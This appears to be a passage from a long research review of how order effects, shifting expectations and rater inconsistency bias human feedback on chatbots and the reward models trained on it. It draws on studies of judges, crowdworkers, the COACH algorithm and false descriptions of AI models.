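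The loan experiment has a possible flaw. Most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so a bad loan was a little more likely after a good one, and an officer who noticed this would have been right to alternate. But the experimenters told the officers that the loans were randomly selected. Officers whose pay depended on accuracy also had the most to gain from noticing the pattern, and they alternated less. Among officers with moderate approval rates, the effect was 5 points when pay depended on accuracy, down from 23. The effect also remained when Chen and colleagues controlled for whether the current loan was good.

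We can probably learn more about thumbs ratings from the conditions that strengthen or weaken the effect than from its size. For umpires, the effect was ten to fifteen times larger on pitches near the edge of the strike zone than on obvious ones. It was weaker among loan officers who spent longer on an application, and among more experienced officers and judges. Among judges, it was about three times as large when two successive applicants had the same nationality. A crowdworker who earns a flat fee, clicks quickly and sees many similar answers of middling quality would face nearly all the conditions that strengthen the effect.

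Chen and colleagues think the gambler's fallacy explains their results best, but they can't rule out contrast. Contrast should depend on how good the previous case was, while the simplest form of the gambler's fallacy depends only on the previous verdict. After controlling for that verdict, they found that the estimated strength of the previous asylum case or loan application had no reliable effect on the next decision. This favours the gambler's fallacy, but the estimates of strength were imprecise, and a judge's verdict may reflect the merits of a case better than a researcher's formula does. Umpires were slightly more likely to call the next pitch a ball after an obvious strike than after a marginal one, which fits contrast.

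The evidence against some other explanations is stronger. Umpires' calls depended less on the previous call when it was wrong than when it was correct, which counts against the idea that they were making up for earlier mistakes. For judges and umpires, the latest decision mattered more than an earlier one even when the total number of recent yeses was the same, so a private quota of yeses does not fit their decisions well.

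The gambler's fallacy may apply less to ordinary chatbot users. Asylum cases and loan files are separate items that arrive in no particular order, but a user who rates several answers in one conversation is judging the same chatbot and can reasonably take one good answer as a sign that the next will be good.

### Speed dates and dating photos

Saurabh Bhargava and Ray Fisman found more direct evidence of contrast in a 2014 study of speed dating, where people meet a series of partners and say yes or no to seeing each one again. The more attractive the previous partner, the less likely people were to say yes to the next. Only recent partners mattered, which counts against the idea that people were rationing their yeses or gradually learning what to expect. The effect was strongest for partners of middling attractiveness and came almost entirely from men. It weakened with experience but didn't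 disappear.

*Love at second sight* (Taubert, Van der Burg and Alais, 2016) found the opposite with photographs. Sixteen female students judged men's profile pictures from a dating website, pressing a key for "attractive" or "unattractive". They saw each of 30 pictures ten times, in random order, for 0.3 seconds at a time. The students were more likely to judge a face attractive if the previous face was attractive, and the face before that had a weaker effect in the same direction. As a check, Taubert and colleagues tested whether the next face, which the student had not yet seen, predicted the current judgment, and it did not.

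These clicks have the same form as thumbs ratings, but the students might just have been pressing the same key twice. A second experiment with 16 other women therefore showed half the pictures upside down, which disrupts how people perceive faces. If the students were only repeating key presses, orientation shouldn't matter. A more attractive first face raised the share of "attractive" verdicts on the next one by about 9 percentage points when the two pictures had the same orientation, and by about 4 points when they didn't. This suggests that the effect came partly from how the students saw the faces and partly from a habit of repeating the last response.

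### Crowdworkers

Mechanisms that affect judges and daters could also affect people who label text for a living. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, re-analysed existing collections of crowdworkers' labels with the regression

Y_t = β0 + β1·Y_(t−1) + β2·Gold + noise.

Here Y_t is the worker's label for the current item, Y_(t−1) is their label for the previous item, and Gold is a trusted label, usually from an expert. If workers judge each item on its merits, Gold predicts the label and β1 is zero. A negative β1 points to contrast or the gambler's fallacy, and a positive β1 points to assimilation.

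Two of the tasks had binary labels. In one, workers judged whether a second sentence followed from a first, and in the other, which of two events happened first. Among workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, β1 was −0.169 for the first task and −0.567 for the second. Mathur and colleagues used a logistic version of the regression for binary labels, so these coefficients are on the same log-odds scale as q − r in the threshold model. If an item has a 50% chance of getting a given label when the previous item did not get it, the chance falls to 46% in the first task and 36% in the second when the previous item did. With every worker included, neither coefficient was statistically significant, perhaps because some people gave every item the same label.

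The regression can't separate contrast from the gambler's fallacy. In the second task, though, it is hard to see how contrast would apply, since "the first event came earlier" is not a higher grade than "the second event came earlier". It seems more likely that raters expected the labels to alternate.

β1 changed sign when workers scored how well a machine translation captured the meaning of a human one. They scored sentences in batches of 100, using a 100-point slider that started in the middle. For reliable workers, β1 was 0.030, so a high score made the next score slightly higher. For workers whose results had failed quality checks, it was 0.192. Among the reliable workers, β1 fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last, possibly because they had settled on how to use the scale.

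The coefficient of 0.030 seems small, but Mathur and colleagues also found that translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a high-scored item than after a low-scored one. They thought this gap was enough to change the ranking of translation systems in a bad case. Developers commonly average several workers' scores to remove individual errors. Here, averaging 15 workers still left a gap of 0.12, because all the workers on a batch had seen the sentences in the same order and averaging doesn't remove an error they share.

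For translations, β1 is probably too low, because the trusted score was an average over workers who had seen the same order, so it already included some of the order effect. The 0.18 and 0.12 gaps, however, may overstate the effect. They are not adjusted for the quality of the current translation, and with only about 1,200 sentence pairs, some of the difference may come from which sentences happened to follow which.

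Larger datasets also show assimilation. Crowdworkers for Microsoft's search engine Bing grade web pages as bad, fair, good, excellent or perfect for a given search. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) examined over 300,000 of these grades from almost 600 trained workers. If the first grade in a session was "bad", later grades in that session were 9% more likely than usual to be "bad". If it was "perfect", later grades were 47% more likely than usual to be "perfect".

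Those percentages are not all due to order, because a lenient worker will tend to start with a high grade and keep giving high grades. The change over a session is better evidence, because the influence of a first impression would fade with time while a worker's general leniency would not. The second grade was the most likely to match the first, the third was less likely, and after about ten grades the match was no better than chance.

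Thomas and colleagues also found slower changes in scores. On a 100-point scale, scores rose by about 1 point per hour of a session, while the workers spent less time on each page. A website gained half a point each time a worker saw it again. Scores also varied with the time of day, from almost 4 points below average in the small hours to nearly 3 points above it around midday. New versions of the search engine usually differ by a few points at most, so a developer who had one version graded at night and another at midday could easily pick the worse one.

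Researchers have also reported order effects in more subjective labelling, such as labelling hate speech and offensive language (Beck and colleagues, 2024). In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator reported that after scoring several highly subjective texts in a row, they became more sensitive to objectivity and tended to give the next texts lower subjectivity scores. This is one person's impression, but it is a first-hand description of a contrast effect.

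### Why the signs disagree

Contrast and assimilation can occur together, so the sign of an order effect depends partly on which one a researcher measures. In *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, Huang, He and colleagues (2018) had 25 female students rate the attractiveness of 80 men's faces twice each, on a scale from 1 to 8, with each face on screen for three seconds. Another group had already rated the faces, and these independent ratings let the researchers separate the effect of the previous face from the effect of the student's previous rating.

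Each extra point in the previous rating raised the current rating by 0.21 points on average, but each extra point in the previous face's value lowered it by 0.23 points when the previous rating was held fixed. The first effect was positive for 24 of the 25 students, and the second was negative for all of them.

Suppose the previous face is one point more attractive. The student will rate that face about 1.09 points higher, which raises the next rating by 0.21 × 1.09, or 0.23. Contrast lowers the next rating by 0.23, so on these averages the two effects cancel almost exactly, although both are clearly present.

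A researcher who compared each rating only with the previous face's value would conclude that order hardly matters, but using only the previous rating instead would produce a positive correlation of roughly 0.16 and lead them to report assimilation. This could help explain why the regression on translation scores, which used the previous rating, was positive, while the speed-dating result, which used the previous partner's attractiveness, was negative. It can't be the whole explanation, because Taubert and colleagues still found assimilation when they used other people's ratings of the previous face.

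Viewing time also seems to matter. In *Serial Dependency in Face Attractiveness Perception* (Alais, Rhodes and Van der Burg, 2016), the pull towards the previous face appeared after a glimpse of 56 milliseconds, grew with viewing times up to 250 milliseconds and then levelled off. Alais and colleagues contrast this with the opposite effect, which follows sustained exposure to one image. A speed date, which lasts minutes, is closer to sustained exposure than to a glimpse.

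The length of the earlier run may have a similar influence. Thomas and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which Falk Scholer and others controlled the quality of the first twenty documents that people graded for relevance to a search. People who began with good documents graded the next 28 about 0.3 points lower, on a four-point scale, than people who began with poor ones. But when Milad Shokouhi and colleagues showed people just two documents in 2015, people were more likely to grade the second "perfect" if the first was "perfect". Raters may anchor their next score on a single item but learn from twenty in a row what quality to expect.

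Assimilation, the pull towards the previous rating, weakened when Huang and colleagues had students say their ratings aloud instead of pressing keys, which suggests that some of it comes from repeating a movement. In another of their experiments, faces alternated with ringtones. Assimilation remained, perhaps because a rater can repeat a number after any kind of item, but the contrast with the previous item disappeared. Contrast may therefore need two consecutive items of the same kind.

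Asylum decisions and judgments of dating photos both have two response options but showed order effects in opposite directions, so the number of options alone doesn't determine the direction. To commit the gambler's fallacy, a rater needs some idea of how often each answer should come up. A loan officer who had been told that about two-thirds of the loans were good had such an idea, but somebody glancing at faces may not.

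These findings weakly suggest contrast in chatbot ratings, because users spend longer on an answer than on a photograph and click too rarely to fall into a habit of pressing the same button. A crowdworker rating a long queue of short answers is more prone to assimilation. But successive prompts often have little in common, which should weaken contrast, and blind votes on chatbots in 2023 and 2024 show no short-run contrast.

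### A separate random order for each rater

Developers can reduce much of this problem without knowing the sign of the order effect. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker the items in a separate random order. Suppose a good item raises the next score by 0.09 standard deviations and a bad one lowers it by 0.09, which matches their gap of 0.18. If fifteen workers all see a translation straight after a good one, its average score is 0.09 too high, and adding more workers in the same order won't reduce that error. With separate orders, the translation follows a good item for some workers and a bad one for others, so the typical error in the average is 0.09/√15, or about 0.02, and it keeps shrinking as more workers take part. Random orders stop the errors from consistently favouring particular answers, but they don't remove the order effect from any individual rating, and random shifts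 in the threshold still flatten a reward fitted to the clicks.

A shared order does less harm when the aim is only to rank whole systems. If the order mixes the systems at random, each system's translations follow good and bad items about equally often, and the errors largely cancel over many sentences. Mathur and colleagues were more worried about scores for individual sentences, especially when developers use them to train automatic measures of translation quality. The same concern applies to reward models, which learn from labels on individual responses.

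The random order has to include everything the developer wants to compare. Suppose model A's answers have an average quality of 3 and model B's an average of 1, and each extra unit of quality in one answer raises the threshold for the next by 0.2. In a mixed order, both models' answers face the same threshold on average, so the gap between them stays at 2. If raters see all of A's answers in one block and all of B's in another, A's answers face a threshold 0.4 higher, and the gap shrinks to 1.6. Shuffling the answers within each block wouldn't change this. For similar reasons, Thomas and colleagues advise developers to send all systems' results for grading at the same time, and to have workers grade some items in more than one batch to reveal any drift.

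Researchers can't randomize the order of answers in a real conversation, because users choose what to ask next, often in response to the answer they have just read. For example, when a user complains about a wrong answer, the corrected answer always comes straight after a bad one. If raters judge answers by contrast with the previous one, corrections will get more thumbs-up than their quality deserves. Collecting more ratings won't remove this advantage, because nearly every user sees corrections in that order.

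## Experiments that changed what people expected of an AI system

In an ordinary conversation, a user's expectations and the chatbot's answers change together, so a change in the ratings could come from either. Experimenters can separate the two by changing what people expect while keeping the system's behaviour the same. Economists got mixed results when they changed people's expectations in experiments with wages and mugs. AI researchers have run similar experiments with a virtual dog, people posing as chatbots, and language models presented under false names. In these experiments, high expectations sometimes lowered ratings and sometimes raised them.

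### The virtual dog

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square on a grid as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. The researchers told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares. Alright dogs avoided them but took a detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

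After every step, workers gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels that ranged from a mild electric shock and scolding, through "do nothing" at zero, to praise and treats. Each dog walked to the goal three times, following a script that the feedback could not change. The first two walks matched the dog's description, but on the third every dog took the detour. The first step of that walk was the same for every dog, and MacGlashan and colleagues compared the feedback workers gave for it.

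| Earlier walks | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Feedback was significantly higher after bad walks than in the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. For binary feedback, the medians are more useful than the means. At least half the workers with a bad dog gave the step +24 or more, and at least half of those with a good dog gave it −18 or less. With thumbs buttons, the first group would probably have given the same step mostly thumbs-up and the second mostly thumbs-down. We can't be sure, because a slider allows mild disapproval, and someone who mildly disapproves might not press a button.

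Earlier researchers had noticed that people give less feedback as a learner improves, but tired trainers would do that too. Fatigue is a poor explanation here, because all the workers had watched two earlier walks and their feedback changed from reward to punishment. The experiment doesn't show whether the workers' standards came from the walks or from the words "bad" and "good", because every worker was given both.

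### Feedback as a measure of improvement

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that human feedback resembles the advantage function, a quantity from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward a learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. Let V(s) be the average of Q over all the actions the learner might take, weighted by how likely it is to take each one. The advantage is

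A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

or how much better the action is than the learner's usual behaviour. It has the same form as q − r in the threshold model. Q plays the part of quality, and the trainer's threshold is whatever the learner normally achieves.

For example, suppose a learner can choose between three actions worth 0, 6 and 10 points, and these values stay fixed while it learns.

| Stage of learning | Chance of choosing the 0, 6 and 10-point actions | Usual performance V | Advantage of the 6-point action | Advantage of the 10-point action |
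|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.8 | +5.2 | +9.2 |
| Middle | 20%, 40%, 40% | 6.4 | −0.4 | +3.6 |
| Late | 5%, 5%, 90% | 9.3 | −3.3 | +0.7 |

A trainer who rewards advantage will praise the second-best action early on and punish it later, although it is worth 6 points throughout. Praise for the best action also fades from 9.2 to 0.7, which would explain why trainers give less feedback as learners improve. MacGlashan and colleagues consider this a sensible way to teach, because the learner always has a way to improve and the trainer doesn't have to keep rewarding what the learner already does well.

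The advantage function doesn't fit all the dog results. An alright dog usually took the detour, so the advantage of taking it again was about zero, but the workers gave it an average of −18.3, significantly below zero. They may have compared the dog partly with its own past and partly with the route they were supposed to teach. They may also have lost patience with a dog that had ignored their feedback twice.

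If feedback does measure advantage, a learner can use it directly. MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm for this called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). After each action, it changes the learner's parameters θ by

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the learner takes action a in situation s, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that raises this probability fastest. α sets the step size, and f is the trainer's feedback. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves the learner unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the learner trying some actions more often than others.

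COACH can still work when a trainer's threshold moves. Suppose a trainer becomes stricter and gives every action in some situation 5 points less than before. The effects of the deduction cancel out on average, because the probabilities of the actions must add up to 1 and can't all fall at once. Individual updates may still push the learner the wrong way, but over many attempts it moves towards the better actions.

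One-bit feedback gives only part of this protection. If a thumbs-up counts as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1, a rater with a threshold of 1 in the threshold model gives answers of quality 2 and 1 average feedback of 0.46 and 0. If the threshold rises to 3, the averages fall to −0.46 and −0.76. The better answer still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 0.46 to 0.30, so the learner needs more clicks to detect it.

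An older method called TAMER treats feedback as a score to predict, much as a reward model does. MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case where this goes wrong, using a small wheeled robot. A trainer rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer gave it one reward, and it drove forward. Because one reward was less than the earlier burst, TAMER had lowered its estimate for staying still below its estimate for driving. With COACH, any reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to do so. A reward model trained on several months of thumbs has a similar weakness, because it fits one score to clicks that people may have given by different standards.

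In the same robot tests, COACH learned all five behaviours that the trainer tried to teach, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. But the trainer was one of the researchers, and deliberately gave the kind of feedback that COACH was built for. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) adapted COACH to neural networks and tested it in the video game Minecraft. The same caution applies, because two of the researchers trained the program themselves. They used fewer than a hundred signals, and gave fewer as it improved.

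Arumugam and colleagues used feedback of +1, −1 or 0, where 0 meant no feedback from the trainer. These values are close to a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and no click. COACH ignores missing feedback, but Meta's model of heart reactions counted it as a negative example. If users stop praising a behaviour once they expect it, a model like Meta's learns to score it lower, while COACH leaves the behaviour unchanged.

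COACH's guarantees also depend on the kind of feedback people give. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, showed that the original version works when feedback measures advantage but can settle on a poor policy when the trainer marks each action right or wrong by a fixed standard. This happens because COACH gives too much weight to distant rewards, an error that shouldn't matter when a single answer is the whole task. They corrected the weighting and proved that the new version converges under both kinds of feedback. In their simulations, TAMER did well with right-or-wrong marks but had difficulty with advantage feedback, so developers who use a method like TAMER need to know which kind their raters are giving.

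The dog experiment and COACH are the strongest evidence that a moving standard can carry useful information. If a trainer praises a mediocre step because it is an improvement, the learner finds out which way to go. This works best when the trainer has watched the learner for a while and the learner responds at once. But someone who presses a thumbs button has seen only a few of the answers the model might have given. The developer may also train on the click weeks later, when the model's usual performance has changed, and mix it with clicks from people with different expectations.

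### Chatbots under false descriptions

People often start using a chatbot with only a company's description or a friend's opinion to go on. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They had 162 Americans each work with one of six language models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Each participant first saw a page introducing a model from the same family, with its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For 54 people, the page described the model they would use. For another 54 it described a more capable model (the oversold group), and for the remaining 54 a less capable one (the undersold group). An oversold participant might be using GPT-3.5 and think it was GPT-5.

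Everyone then did three tasks with the model: recreating a target picture, writing to an employer about a sales job, and inventing funny acronyms. Before and after the session, participants rated the model's usefulness and ease of use from 1 to 5 and its intelligence from 1 to 7.

| Description of the model | Usefulness and ease of use, before | Intelligence, before | Change in ratings after use |
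|---|---|---|---|
| Better than it was | 4.21 | 5.46 | Down |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 | Slightly down |
| Worse than it was | 3.96 | 4.79 | Up |

The gap between the oversold and undersold groups narrowed after people used the model, but it did not close. Morabito and colleagues also found that ratings changed more when the description was further from the truth, even after controlling for which model people had used.

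They needed that adjustment because the groups had used different mixes of models, since nobody can oversell the best model in a family or undersell the worst. Two-thirds of the oversold group used the weakest model in its family and none used the strongest, and these proportions were reversed in the undersold group. The remaining gap is more striking because the oversold users still had a higher opinion of their models, which were worse on average.

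Two details weaken the result a little. Morabito and colleagues list statistical tests for the gap before use and the changes afterwards, but not for the gap that remained at the end. One sentence in their procedure also places the first ratings before the description, and in that order the description couldn't have caused the initial gap. But they assume the opposite order in the rest of their analysis, and such a large difference in the intelligence ratings would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

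The description had no detectable effect on the quality of people's work, which GPT-5 scored from 1 to 5. The capability of the model people actually used accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores. The description accounted for less than 1%, which was not statistically significant.

### Why disappointed users still gave higher ratings

These results are a problem for a simple threshold account. If a flattering description only raises r, the oversold users should have been harder to please and given the lowest final ratings. Their ratings did fall, as expected of disappointed people, but stayed higher than those of the undersold users.

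Expectation-disconfirmation theory, which the marketing researcher Richard Oliver set out in 1980, could explain this. In this theory, satisfaction depends on both the expectation and the disconfirmation, the gap between what people expected and what they got. A high expectation raises satisfaction directly, because people start with a favourable opinion, but it also makes disappointment more likely. The threshold model includes only the disappointment. Morabito and colleagues take the theory to predict that experience will eliminate the effect of the description, but Oliver's version allows some of the effect to remain.

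Suppose a user's final opinion is 40% first impression and 60% experience, and that everyone's experience with the model merits an intelligence rating of 5.1. The oversold group's average would drop from 5.46 to 5.24, and the undersold group's would rise from 4.79 to 4.98. The gap would shrink from 0.67 to 0.27 without reversing. Combining impressions and experience this way is reasonable, since three short tasks are weak evidence about a chatbot and the description seemed informative.

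Morabito and colleagues also examined what predicted the change in each person's ratings. After every task, participants noted whether the model fell short of, met or exceeded their expectations. The coefficients below show how many standard deviations the change in ratings rose for each one-standard-deviation increase in the predictor. Self-efficacy here means people's confidence that they could do the task with the chatbot.

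| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease of use | Change in intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations met | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in self-efficacy | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |

Neither coefficient for quality was statistically significant. Morabito and colleagues conclude that people's ratings depend on the experience of using a model and hardly at all on what they produce with it.

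The figures for quality may be too low, because GPT-5's scores were a noisy measure and noise weakens correlations. The scores were least reliable on the messages and acronyms, the two tasks where the more capable models did better and users had a difference in quality to notice. On those tasks, the scores correlated with the average of three human raters at only 0.17 and 0.16, compared with 0.58 on the pictures, where the more capable models did not do significantly better. The figures for expectations may be too high, because the same person reported both whether the model met expectations and what they thought of it, and a good mood could improve both answers.

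The ratings after each task are closer to a thumbs click than the overall ratings are. These ratings ran from 1 (fell short) to 3 (exceeded expectations), and the description made no significant difference to them for the pictures or the messages. For the acronyms, the undersold group averaged 2.37, the oversold group 2.06 and the accurately informed group 1.98. The undersold group's higher average looks like the pleasant surprise that the threshold model predicts, but most of that group used the strongest models, which were better at acronyms, so we can't attribute the whole difference to low expectations. The oversold group had weaker models than the accurately informed group but were no more disappointed.

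Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to public leaderboards that rank models by users' votes. This seems too strong for leaderboards that use blind side-by-side votes, because voters don't know which model wrote which answer and a model's reputation can't easily bias their choice.

### Toddlers and executives

An earlier experiment found the opposite effect for competence. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) had 260 people plan a holiday with what they thought was a chatbot but was actually a hidden person. Participants first saw a metaphor for the chatbot, such as a toddler, to suggest warmth but little competence, or a shrewd executive, to suggest the reverse. The people writing the replies didn't know which metaphor a participant had seen, so they couldn't adjust their behaviour to it.

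Participants who had seen a low-competence metaphor found the chatbot more usable, and were more willing to adopt it and cooperate with it, than those who had seen a high-competence one. Khadpe and colleagues attribute this to contrast with the expectation that the metaphor created. The hidden helpers performed as well as people do, but seemed less competent than the high-competence metaphors had led participants to expect. This differs from an order effect, in which the comparison is with the previous item. In a second study with more metaphors, willingness to adopt the chatbot fell rapidly as the metaphor suggested more competence.

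Expecting warmth had the reverse effect. People who expected a warm chatbot rated it more favourably, talked to it for longer and were more willing to cooperate. Khadpe and colleagues call this assimilation, meaning that people interpret an experience to fit their expectations. They also cite earlier work in which users rated an interactive system higher after reading a positive review of it and lower after a negative one.

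In a third study, people said they would rather try chatbots that sounded competent and warm. The same description can therefore attract users and then make them harder to satisfy. It could also affect who gives feedback, because a company that advertises competence will collect ratings from people who came expecting it.

Khadpe and colleagues and Morabito and colleagues both varied a system's description independently of its behaviour. After use, high expectations of competence had lowered ratings in Khadpe's experiment and raised them in Morabito's. The difference could come from the questions. Khadpe and colleagues asked whether people wanted to keep using a chatbot, which depends on whether it was satisfying. Morabito and colleagues asked how intelligent the model was, which is partly a matter of belief, and their benchmark scores are evidence for that belief in a way that Khadpe's metaphors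 are not. Morabito and colleagues also had participants rate the model before they used it, and people may be reluctant to change their rating much an hour later. These explanations are guesses that neither experiment tested.

### Expectations met and missed, answer by answer

In *Trapped by Expectations*, Liu, Karimnazarov and White (2025) asked 450 crowdworkers to use ChatGPT to help with a decision, such as how to rank three diets or whether employers should use AI in hiring. Each person sent at least four prompts and had to mark every answer as exceeding, meeting or missing their expectations before sending the next prompt. The researchers did not change anyone's expectations, so the correlations they found can't establish what high or low expectations cause.

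Ratings of individual answers correlated only weakly with satisfaction at the end of the session. The correlation was 0.169 for the share of answers that exceeded expectations, −0.143 for the share that missed them, 0.159 for the rating of the first answer, and 0.147 for the rating of the last. The average time people spent writing a prompt was a slightly better predictor, at 0.192. A person's ratings of single answers may therefore be a poor guide to what they think of the whole conversation.

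The results show no sign of loss aversion, which would make missed expectations count for more than exceeded ones. This is only a hint, because a correlation also depends on how much each share varies between people, and three categories can't show how large a shortfall was.

Frequent ChatGPT users were more likely than others to mark answers as meeting or exceeding their expectations. If experience only raised people's thresholds, we would expect the opposite. But frequent users may have learned to write better prompts or to expect only what the chatbot can do, and people who were disappointed early may have stopped using it. The comparison also covers different people at a single time, so it can't show whether anyone's standards changed over months of use.

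After an answer that missed expectations, people wrote longer prompts with a wider vocabulary. Their disappointment could therefore affect the quality of the next answer, even from the same model, as well as the standard they judged it by. Expectations may also have changed how people prompted in Morabito and colleagues' acronym task. The oversold group sent more messages than the undersold group, and shorter ones, although weaker models could also have made them retry more often.

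### When a high expectation lifts a rating

A small change to the threshold model can produce both results. Suppose a description raises a user's expectations by an amount e. It may lead the user to read the answer more charitably, which raises perceived quality by c · e, and it may also make the user more demanding, which raises the threshold by d · e. The chance of a thumbs-up is then

σ(q − r + (c − d) · e).

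A high expectation raises the rating when c is larger than d and lowers it when d is larger. For example, suppose e = 1 and an answer has q − r = 1, which normally gets a thumbs-up 73% of the time. The chance rises to 80% if c is 0.6 and d is 0.2, and falls to 62% if c is 0.1 and d is 0.6.

The experiments suggest some conditions that favour one or the other. Seeing a learner do better gives a rater a definite standard, and the dog's trainers punished a step that fell below it. A description leaves more room for interpretation. How easily people can check an answer also seems to matter. Users can check whether a holiday planner found a suitable trip, but whether its tone was warm is partly a matter of opinion, which would fit the opposite effects of competence and warmth. The intelligence ratings in the false-description experiment fit this less well, unless three short tasks were too few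 for users to tell how intelligent a model was.

What people are rating probably matters too. An overall opinion of a chatbot can include everything the user has heard about it, so a good reputation should help. When people rate a single step or answer, they have more room to compare it with what they expected at that moment. Thumbs ratings are for single answers, so the dog experiment may be the better guide to them, even though its trainers were teaching and most chatbot users are only trying to get something done.

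None of these researchers collected thumbs clicks on fixed answers while changing what raters expected, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to thumbs feedback. If they do, announcing a much more capable model could move a company's approval rate in different directions for different requests. Users might give more thumbs-up to career advice, which they can't easily check, and fewer to code that doesn't run. A reward model trained on those clicks would learn to score career advice higher and code lower, even if the quality of both had stayed the same.

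## Repeated and secretly swapped ratings

A moving reference point can distort a rating only if the rater already has some opinion of the answer. One way to check for such an opinion is to have the same person rate the same answer twice, but Ghafouri and colleagues note that people who collect feedback rarely do this.

### Asking the same person again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest. Participants saw two chatbot answers to the same query and chose between them on a five-point scale, from "A much better" to "B much better". Ten people came back three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. Choices of "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers left them out when they tested models.

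Very different kinds of rater could produce a repeat rate of 68%. Raters who have an 80% chance of favouring one particular answer each time they see a pair will repeat themselves 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). So will raters who have fixed opinions on 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. The sample is also small, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 57% to 79%.

These were side-by-side choices, so a general rise or fall in someone's standards should mostly cancel out. The reversals probably have other causes, such as random error, a lack of opinion, or a change in how much people cared about detail or brevity that day.

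Some judgments are much steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pair again after a long delay, in the opposite order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. But similarity is more clearly defined than quality, and even a one-point change can matter if, for example, someone gives a thumbs-up to anything they rate 4 or higher and their rating moves from 3 to 4.

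People may also change their answers because they have learned something, so the new answer can be better than the old one. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), raters identified social influence techniques in texts and later relabelled the same texts. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Raters agreed with their earlier selves at 0.442 on average and with one another at about 0.32. The researchers point out that perfect agreement with one's earlier labels would rule out any gain in competence.

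Averages over many raters can be very reproducible even when individual raters are inconsistent. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collects preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, estimates from random halves of the data agreed, with a reliability of 0.966 to 0.975. But if everyone's standards had drifted in the same direction, both halves would share the drift and still agree.

### Similar items in two public datasets

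Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for similar prompts rated by the same person, using software that compares the meaning of sentences. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses out of 100, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. The researchers called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 19.9% of pairs (136 of 683) were inconsistent, compared with 35.7% (240 of 673) in PluriHarms.

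Many of these people had not contradicted themselves. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical responses. In the others, the responses differed, and the rater may have had a good reason to prefer one. The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. A check of a much larger set of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold found 54.9% inconsistent, presumably in part because it compared many different responses to similar prompts.

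The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues expected the scores to differ for four of them. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and its partner asked what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. The three pairs they considered equivalent are a fairer test. In those pairs, about 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points, and 16.7% by more than 30.

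One PRISM rater saw the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. With thumbs buttons, this rater would probably have given the same reply one thumbs-down and one thumbs-up.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. They measured inconsistency differently for this analysis, comparing how much a person's scores varied among prompts on the same theme with how much they varied among a random selection of prompts the person had scored. A rater who carefully distinguished mild prompts from severe ones could therefore look inconsistent.

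They then simulated panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn only from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The 18.6% seems to combine the two, since 28 is 18.7% of the dataset's 150 prompts. If so, removing the less consistent raters changed only about 11% of verdicts. The more consistent half also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others made the panel stricter. That alone would change some close verdicts, even if every rater's opinions were stable.

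### Four kinds of inconsistent rating

To find out why people contradicted themselves, Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 PRISM cases in which a person's scores for the same response from the same model differed by at least 15 points. They sorted these cases into four categories.

| Category | What they think happened | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no real opinion | A greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 (57%) |
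| Constructed preference | The rater formed an opinion on the spot, from whatever seemed important then | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 (32%) |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misread the response or the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | 4 (9%) |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater had a real opinion that was not yet firm | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | 1 (2%) |

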